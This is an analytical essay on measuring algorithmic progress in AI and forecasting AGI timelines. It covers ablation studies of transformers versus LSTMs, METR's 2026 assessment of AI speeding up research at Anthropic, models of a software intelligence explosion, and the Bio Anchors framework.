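Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can reduce the measured training compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depends on. Epoch AI points out that this kind of saving does not extend the frontier. If the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it gives a copy that takes less compute to train, not a better model for another 10²⁵ FLOP.

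Distillation is therefore a good explanation for fast catch-up, but it probably doesn't explain the frontier estimates. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excluded distilled models from its main analysis and found 6× a year. With them included, the figure was 5×. If distillation were responsible for most of the trend, including those models should have raised the rate. (Companies don't always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have stayed in the main analysis.)

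Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to divide up the gains in one case. Nanochat, a small LLM by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes guesses that this could break down as follows:

- 6× from cheaper hardware;
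- 8× from better data;
- 5× from better learning algorithms;
- 2.5× from software that makes fuller use of the chips.

Excluding hardware, the gain is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year, and better data accounts for a little under half of it on a logarithmic scale. These figures are guesses by someone who says he has never trained an LLM, but they show that data can be the largest single source of progress and still account for less than half of it. Millidge suggests testing this directly by training an old design and a new one on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

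The answer matters for AGI because improvements in data may not carry over from one skill to another. A better algorithm could help a model learn almost anything, while a thousand worked tax returns mostly help it with tax. If developers have to buy examples for each profession separately, progress will slow wherever experts are expensive or good work is hard to recognise. Millidge sees the need for so much expert data as a slight reason to expect AGI later. The argument is weaker for work that a computer can check, because models can practise it without experts.

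### Why the figures cannot date a new method

Every model behind these estimates is a deep learning system. The record includes a method only once it works well enough to be compared with its rivals, so it omits research programmes that failed or are still at an early stage. The estimates therefore measure how fast deep learning has been improving, not the probability that someone will discover a different method by 2030 or 2040. In a forecast that averages over several paths, they mainly help with the estimate for present methods.

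The record includes one major change of design, from older networks to the transformer. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 3 to 46), which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. This figure covers only tasks that the older networks could also do, so it is not a good basis for predicting how much the next new method will contribute.

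Hernandez and Brown saw this problem in their own result. Their measurements begin with AlexNet, which leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed by reaching an accuracy no earlier system had achieved. They suggest that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program for playing Atari games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 or more times the compute AlphaGo used.

The estimates are more useful for the period after a discovery. Greenblatt imagined a new method whose first version needs a thousand times too much compute. If efficiency improved 10× a year, developers would remove that inefficiency in three years. At 3× a year, they would need more than six. A young method might improve faster than this. Hernandez and Brown found that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with an eighth of the compute about a year later. They also found that OpenAI needed a fifth of the compute when it retrained its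 program for the video game Dota after two months. But in both cases a single laboratory was improving its own recent system, on a game with clear rules.

Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved the efficiency of LLM training less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. If so, LLM developers got close to the best version of their algorithm quite early, and the developers of a brain-like system might do the same. That would support his view that little work will remain once such a system becomes impressive. He considers this weak evidence. The 44-fold gain in image classification suggests that a method can keep improving for years after its first success.

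## Experiments that separate better algorithms from larger scale

The record of released models shows how fast training became more efficient, but not which inventions made it so. To find out, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT rebuilt older language models and compared them with newer ones in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and since revised. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the inventions that Gundlach's team tested explained less than a factor of ten of that gain.

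### Removing one improvement at a time

The team started with a small modern transformer that learned to predict ordinary web text. They then swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one:

- the activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs (SwiGLU or the older GeLU);
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing between layers within a steady range (RMSNorm before each step or layer normalisation after it);
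- positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text (rotary or sinusoidal);
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each stage of training (cosine or inverse square root);
- the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into changes of the weights (AdamW or the older SGD).

For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error on text outside the training data. Most efficiency gains were below 2×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

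The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Multiplying separately measured improvements therefore tends to overestimate the total.

Three other improvements were too hard to test with this setup, so the team took estimates from other research: 2× for mixture-of-experts (a design in which each token passes through only a few parts of a large network), 1.68× for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and at most 3× for better data. Multiplied by the earlier 7.9×, these give about 80×, which is still 275 times too small.

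### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. As they added compute, the transformer's error fell faster than the LSTM's, so the gap between them widened. The gap between the modern transformer and one with several older components stayed roughly constant.

In the first version of the paper, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the advantage at 26× for 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A power law through these two points has the form

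gain = 6.3 × (*C*/10¹⁵)ᵏ

Between the two points, compute *C* rises 30-fold and the gain rises 4.1-fold, from 6.3× to 26×, so *k* = ln(4.1)/ln(30), or about 0.42. At 10²³ FLOP, which is 10⁸ times the compute at the first point, the formula gives a gain of about 14,000×.

The paper's own total for 2025, when its trend for notable models reaches roughly that much compute, was 21,400×. This includes 2× for mixture-of-experts, so the comparable figure is about 10,700×, which is fairly close to the estimate from just two points.

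The revised version, which includes larger LSTMs, has different figures.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's advantage at the smaller scale | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer's advantage at the larger scale | 26× | 29× |
| *k* from these two points | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Two-point line extended to 10²³ FLOP | 14,000× | 9,000× |
| Paper's total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
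| Part from LSTMs to early transformers | 725× | 352× |
| Part from Chinchilla's balance of data and model size | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Part from everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× |

The measured advantage rose at both scales, but the extrapolated advantage fell by a third, because a slightly smaller *k* makes a large difference over eight orders of magnitude.

The Chinchilla change corrected a mistake about how to spend compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the researchers behind a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. At the sizes Kaplan had tested, the two recipes hardly differ. By the paper's formula, Chinchilla's recipe is 1.2 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP,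 3.7 times at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²², and about 7 times at 10²³. (This assumes that developers really followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which is unclear for many models.)

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the revised total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× it was meant to explain. Better data and tokenisation, which Gundlach and his co-authors considered too uncertain to include, could account for up to about 5× of this 6.5× gap.

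### How growth in compute can look like better algorithms

If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, a company can appear to improve its algorithms every year just by buying more chips. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. With an exponent *k* of 0.38, the transformer's lead would grow by 4.1^0.38, or 1.7×, each year without any new ideas. The paper's own extrapolation gives growth of 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series of models shows a constant 2× gain from mixture-of-experts and no year-to-year progress.

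To estimate how far today's models are from AGI, a forecaster should measure progress relative to those models, because a growing lead over LSTMs brings AGI no closer. Suppose an estimate of 3× a year includes a factor of 1.63 a year that comes only from this growing lead. The improvement over current methods is then 3/1.63, or about 1.8× a year. In the earlier example, where AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, the wait rises from 8.4 years to about 15 if compute doesn't grow, but only from 3.4 years to 4.2 if compute grows 5× a year.

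This correction doesn't apply equally to every estimate. Statistical studies can compare models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, but this only poorly separates the effect of compute from that of time, because compute has risen over time. The correction applies most to the 2024 estimate, whose data go back to the LSTM era. The 2025 estimates compare transformers with other transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot have inflated them, though newer scale-dependent methods could have.

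### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach's team ran experiments of up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and drew conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" and points out that the advantage of better algorithms might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

The extrapolation can be checked at the compute levels of 2017, where the revised paper gives the transformer an advantage of about 77×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20 to 50× from translation results published in 2017. The best older model for English to French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of 23. A larger transformer roughly matched a combination of older models that had used about 50 times as much compute. Gundlach and his co-authors consider 77× only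 slightly higher than earlier estimates, and credit Ho and colleagues with a figure of 60× for the same change. The 60× figure is weak support for 77× because it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 study's central estimate of about 7×. The extrapolated line may be somewhat too high even at 2017 levels, and any error in its slope would matter more at higher compute.

The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done very little work on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and his co-authors found that one setting made a large difference. When they stopped randomly switching off units during training, a small LSTM's error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that a combination of settings they didn't try could narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change how it grows.

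The study also omits the later stages of training and takes its figures for data from other people's work. Both limitations matter for recent progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A method whose advantage grows with compute cannot explain that improvement, which Epoch AI thinks probably came from better data. The scale-dependent account is therefore more convincing for the years up to 2023 than for the years since. Even for the earlier period, the evidence establishes the direction of the effect much better than its size.

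### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes draws heavily on these experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. He argues that people use "algorithmic progress" for five different things:

- better learning algorithms, where his figure of less than 10× since 2018 works out at about 30% a year;
- techniques that let models handle long texts, which he considers very important but cannot quantify;
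- optimisations for particular chips and training setups;
- better data, including the output of larger models;
- changes that he doesn't think efficiency can really measure, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning, images and tools.

Byrnes guesses that optimisations could make a careless early version 20 times faster, but they have a ceiling, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. He doesn't believe they could bring tenfold gains every two years indefinitely.

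Byrnes uses this to question Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, but Byrnes thinks his remarks imply at least 3,000× over the period and finds even that unbelievable. He suspects double counting. For example, a company whose chips are busy 60% of the time might buy more of them, and the extra traffic between chips might bring this down to 40%. If its engineers then get it back to 60%, the company records a 1.5× improvement in software. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips at their full value would count that 1.5× twice. This explanation is plausible, though Amodei has seen unpublished methods that Byrnes hasn't.

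Byrnes's own estimates are also uncertain. In the first version of his essay, he credited better learning algorithms with only 3 to 5×, and he raised this to 10× after comments from readers. His breakdown of the 600-fold saving between GPT-2 and nanochat is consistent with the new figure, but he picked the factors himself, so it shows only that his account is possible. Because GPT-2 and nanochat are both small transformers, comparing them also leaves out the switch from LSTMs and any gain that appears only in large models.

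One reader objected that reasoning training belongs with the efficiency gains, because a small model with such training can match a much larger one without it. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold, which would make this one change as big as everything Byrnes credits to better learning algorithms since 2018. The reader added that data and methods are hard to separate here, because practice problems were of little use until someone invented a way to train on them.

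Byrnes agrees that reasoning training is important, but he leaves it out because the claims he disputes concern other kinds of gain, such as lower error in predicting text. That is reasonable for his purpose, but a forecast of AGI has to include reasoning training. Someone who took 30% a year as the whole rate of progress would have missed the change that led to the mathematical results of 2026.

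### Whether small experiments can find big improvements

Sanderson and colleagues sorted seven advances by whether their benefits depend on large amounts of compute.

| Advance | Estimated gain in training | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50× | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7 to 11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 4.8 to 7× | Yes |
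| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory) | none, but the finished model runs faster | Yes |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67× | No |
| FlashAttention (a better use of the chip's memory) | none in FLOP, but 2 to 4× faster | No |

Sanderson and colleagues tested all of these advances except the transformer and mixture-of-experts on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the smaller model, sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed and multi-query attention raised it by half. In the larger one, both left the compute needed nearly unchanged. Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their classification, but the advances they classified as independent of scale changed just as much. The combined gain from those advances fell from 3.5× in the smaller model to 1.8× in the larger. With only two model sizes and a fixed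 number of training steps, the experiment can't establish much about either group of advances.

Other estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts also differ from Gundlach's constant 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two other studies, one of which found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the sizes differ, both studies found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, Gundlach's team understated how much of the progress depends on scale.

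In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, concluded that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. A commenter replied that this confuses the scale at which an advance is most useful with the scale needed to discover it. The original papers on the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all used runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single modern H100 chip could complete in a few hours. The largest training runs in 2025 were about ten million times bigger. An advance that helps mostly at large scale can still be discovered at small scale if researchers can predict how its benefit will grow.

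Small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Small experiments can also lead a laboratory to reject an idea that would work at larger scale, which is harder to notice. For example, a laboratory that tried sparse attention only on the smaller of Sanderson's models would have dropped it.

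The commenter seems right about the past, at least for the big inventions with published histories. The point is less certain for the smaller, secret improvements that laboratories make now, which the commenter accepts may be harder to predict.

### If compute stopped growing

Forethought uses Gundlach's original figures to compare two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400×, doubling about every seven months. If every model had used 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of this smaller gain comes from the one-off switch to transformers, after which the tested improvements would have added very little.

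Less compute also means fewer experiments. The commenter on Josephson's article assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. If a laboratory's compute would otherwise have grown fivefold in a year, a freeze would leave it with a fifth of that compute at the end of the year. The same researchers would then progress √5, or about 2.2, times more slowly. The commenter expects a larger slowdown, about 3.5×, once AI systems do all the research, because those systems also need compute to run.

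These figures suggest that a freeze on compute would at least halve the rate of progress for LLMs. Forethought argues that progress under a freeze could still be faster than the past record implies, because each level of compute makes new ideas workable and researchers then take years to explore them. Reasoning training is a likely example, since it can hardly begin with a model too weak to reach any correct answers. A freeze at 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest recent runs, would leave researchers with methods that nobody could have tried at 10¹⁸. The rate of progress at 10¹⁸ is a poor guide to how many of those methods will work.

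DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with about one-eleventh of the chip-hours. Its final training run took 2.8 million, against 30.8 million for Llama, which also used more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3 had several design improvements and different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But laboratories can develop better data and reasoning problems without larger training runs, so they could continue that work under a freeze on larger runs.

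A freeze would hurt present methods most. The search for new methods could continue, since the original transformer experiments used an amount of compute that is now trivial and would remain so. Existing compute may even make the search easier. Forethought points out that at 10¹⁵ FLOP the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was small enough for careful tuning of the LSTM to hide, but that at 2026 scale even a first, badly built transformer would win by an obvious margin. A new method whose advantage also grew with scale would be easier to recognise today than ten years ago, if someone were willing to test it in a large run.

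Forethought also considers what this means for legal limits on training. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because efficiency is expected to improve 3× a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. At the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates for learning algorithms alone, it would match a run of only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better training data would put the true figure between the two, so a cap would probably remain effective for longer than its supporters feared. The cap would not stop the brain-like system that Byrnes expects, which by his estimate needs only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, a fiftieth of the limit.

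## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Laboratories already use LLMs to improve LLMs. They could also use LLMs to look for whatever LLMs lack, and then the three paths to AGI would no longer be separate. Even if critics are right that LLMs will never become AGI, LLMs could still shorten the wait for a method that does. So forecasters who expect a new method still need to know how much AI speeds up research, and whether it helps with ideas that nobody has got working yet.

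### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

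The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

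The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. The distinction matters for timelines because a single jump would bring AGI closer by a fixed amount, whereas the effect of a faster pace grows every month.

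The earlier period could also make recent progress look too fast by comparison. It began before the first reasoning models and ended well after them, so it mixes a slower pace with a faster one. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the ways its estimate could be wrong. It also notes that Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors helped in late 2025.

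Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Much of it could be interpreted in several ways, so METR's staff remained very uncertain after seeing it.

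Bot Mutiny mentions other limits on METR's independence. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. The assessment is better evidence than a company's statement about itself, but nobody else can repeat it.

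### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would have had without significant help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In the second case, the new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

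The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow 3× a year, effective compute grew 9× a year. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81×.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements can both be true because only the earlier one is about a particular model.

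Expectations are worth counting because a benchmark score measures a finished model, and so reflects research from months before. Anthropic warned investors that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

But the declaration gives a forecaster little information beyond METR's figures. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The document is also meant to warn investors, which gives a company reason to declare such a risk early.

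For months, it had been a close call whether the models had crossed the threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

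### How much faster the researchers must be

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

Part of the progress comes from buying more chips, which AI research does not speed up. In the policy's example, effective compute has to grow 81× in a year instead of 9×. If training compute still grows only 3×, efficiency has to grow 27×, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate of 3× a year. Cotra estimates this speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

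Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of each. To make algorithmic progress three times as fast without extra compute, researchers would have to do 3² = 9 times as much work.

The result depends heavily on the size of the overall speed-up. This table repeats the calculation for several of METR's figures, starting from the policy's example and assuming AI is the only cause.

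| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× as fast | 1.6× as fast | 2.6× |
| 1.4× as fast | 1.8× as fast | 3.2× |
| 2× as fast | 3× as fast | 9× |
| 3× as fast | 5× as fast | 25× |

Cotra then raises her estimate to around 10×, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. She compares this speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one.

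Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12×, which fits her figure well. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

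The amount of code is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. He has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

A reader of Kwa's post describes a case where that inference would fail. The reader can now test many more product ideas in code, but finds good ones about as often as before. If research is like that, experiments could increase eightfold while useful discoveries hardly increased. METR's benchmark data suggest that Anthropic has done better, at least at improving its existing kind of model.

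### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. Whether this is possible depends largely on the returns to software research, *r*. Epoch AI defines *r* so that doubling cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has ever gone into AI software, multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. Each doubling of effort therefore doubles efficiency if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

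Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let *R* be cumulative effort and *A* efficiency, both starting at 1:

*A* = *R*ʳ

Research per year is proportional to *A*, so the time to double *R* is proportional to *R*/*A*, or *R*¹⁻ʳ. Each doubling therefore takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 2¹⁻ʳ years and the third takes 4¹⁻ʳ years.

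| *r* | Length of the first four doublings of effort, in months | Total time | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 87 months | 4× |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months | 16× |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 31 months | 64× |

When *r* is 0.5, AI still improves itself, but each improvement helps too little to offset the growing difficulty of the next, so the acceleration fades. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last. The formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, so *r* would have to fall at some point as software approached its limits.

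Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, because researchers estimate *r* by comparing past gains in efficiency with past growth in effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that existing estimates use the 2024 figure of 3× a year. If the true rate is 10× a year, the logarithm of the yearly gain is 2.1 times as large, and an estimate of 1.2 would rise to about 2.5.

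But part of that 3× may be the transformer's growing lead over older networks, which came from larger training runs, not new research. Removing that part leaves about 1.8× a year, by the earlier calculation, and lowers *r* to about 0.6. So two reasonable corrections to the same estimate give opposite answers.

The table also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". As long as people do part of the work, their speed limits how much each improvement in AI adds to the next.

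### The compute bottleneck

An explosion without new chips would also require AI researchers to make progress without much more compute for experiments. How hard this is depends on how easily labour can replace compute, and Cotra's square-root rule assumes that it can to a fair extent. For example, a researcher who plans and analyses experiments better might learn as much from one as others do from three.

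A stricter view is that research has two steps, thinking and running experiments, which originally took equal time. AI can shorten the thinking, but the experiments still take as long as the chips take to run them. The two views give very different results when compute is fixed.

| Increase in research labour | Speed of research, square-root rule | Speed of research, two separate steps |
|---|---|---|
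| 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 1.98× |
| 10,000× | 100× | just under 2× |

On the second view, no amount of AI labour could more than double the speed of research, and a software intelligence explosion would be impossible whatever the value of *r*.

METR's estimates provide a rough test of the two-step view. Under the central estimate, overall progress is twice as fast, which requires algorithmic progress to be about three times as fast. The two-step view rules this out unless Anthropic also increased its compute for experiments faster than before. The lower estimate of 1.4 requires algorithmic progress to be only 1.8 times as fast, which the two-step view allows. The central estimate therefore counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but it is too uncertain to rule that form out.

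Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A bottleneck could also appear later. If AI makes labour ten times more plentiful while compute grows at its old rate, compute will limit research more than it used to.

The experiments with transformers and LSTMs point to a separate problem, since they suggest that much of the past gain in efficiency appeared only because training runs grew. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would lose this source of progress, however clever they were. Epoch AI points out that the usual models of an explosion leave out this effect and therefore probably overstate how much research effort alone can achieve.

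AI researchers might get around this by finding methods that scale unusually well, even if they look poor in small tests, or many small improvements that work at any scale. They could also build better training data and practice problems, which may depend less on large runs. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay in early 2026, thinks the first two are probably hard, since people would otherwise have found more of these improvements already. He leans against an explosion but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

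METR's later assessment should raise that estimate somewhat. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year, and several forecasters brought their dates forward. But the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence that it will compound. Even a steady doubling of the pace would halve the wait for AGI if present methods lead to it.

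### Whether AI would find a new method

METR measured how fast models improve at well-specified tasks. Most of the research behind that improvement also had a well-specified goal, which was to make LLMs score higher. Researchers looking for a replacement for LLMs have no such score to aim at. An automated search that kept only the best performers would probably discard the kind of approach Byrnes expects, which performs poorly at first.

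Laboratories also have little reason to assign their AI researchers to work outside deep learning while LLMs keep improving. Anthropic could double its pace on LLMs without doing any more of that work. A doubling for LLMs is therefore weak evidence that progress on the other two paths has also doubled.

There are better reasons to expect some help from AI. Many research programmes failed or stalled when compute was scarce and few people worked on them. A small laboratory could now ask AI agents to rebuild and test dozens of these old ideas, each of which used to take a graduate student months. The first transformer experiments needed little compute by today's standards, so the compute bottleneck that threatens LLM research should be much less of a constraint here. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like system needs very little compute to train, it would constrain his path least of all.

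METR's finding that AI still contributes little of great importance on its own partly supports Byrnes's view that LLMs will remain research tools. MoveTheNeedle.news reported that Claude made a crucial suggestion in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against his view. But for forecasting, whether AI is a tool or a researcher matters less than how much it speeds up research. If a tool lets a neuroscientist test ten theories of the cortex in the time that one used to take, it brings the discovery closer even if she has every idea herself.

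The table uses the formula for the next big advance to show how much this speedup could affect the date of AGI. It gives the chance of AGI by 2032, starting from the earlier case of a five-year lag from discovery to AGI and assuming that from 2026 on AI speeds up both the search and the development that follows.

| Speed of research on new methods | If AGI needs an advance like the transformer | If AGI needs an advance like deep learning |
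|---|---|---|
| As before | 10% | 6% |
| 1.5× | 31% | 20% |
| 3× | 59% | 45% |

At 1.5×, six years contain nine years of research at the old speed. The lag takes up five of these, which leaves four for the discovery instead of one, so a modest speed-up triples the chance. The table is too optimistic if the lag is mainly the time needed to build data centres, or if the new method has to learn from slow experience in the physical world, because AI research would not shorten either by much.

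A 3× speedup for unproven methods seems hard to justify today, but about 1.5× is plausible if even a few well-funded groups use AI to pursue them. This doesn't require a software intelligence explosion, because one good discovery would be enough.

How much a critic of LLMs should change her forecast depends on what she thinks they lack. If they lack continual learning or data efficiency, they could help develop that ability without having it, much as engineers who cannot fly design aircraft. If they cannot form original concepts, as Benson-Tilsen argues, they lack what the search most needs, and people would have to supply the concepts.

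The forecaster in the first example still gave about a 26% chance of AGI by 2032 after ruling out LLMs. If she belongs to the first group, she might raise her probabilities for the other two paths from 0.30 to 0.40 and from 0.15 to 0.20, which gives 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 34%. If she agrees with Benson-Tilsen, she should stay much closer to 26%, since faster coding and testing would help only people who already had the right idea.

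## Forecasting models and expert surveys, checked against events

The probabilities in the running example are invented. Forecasters have tried to do better with explicit models and expert surveys, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### How Bio Anchors works

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains this as a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Bio Anchors compares the compute such a model would need using 2020 methods with the compute a developer could afford in each later year.

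Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would require, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took six quantities from biology as possible answers and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 20% | 10³² |
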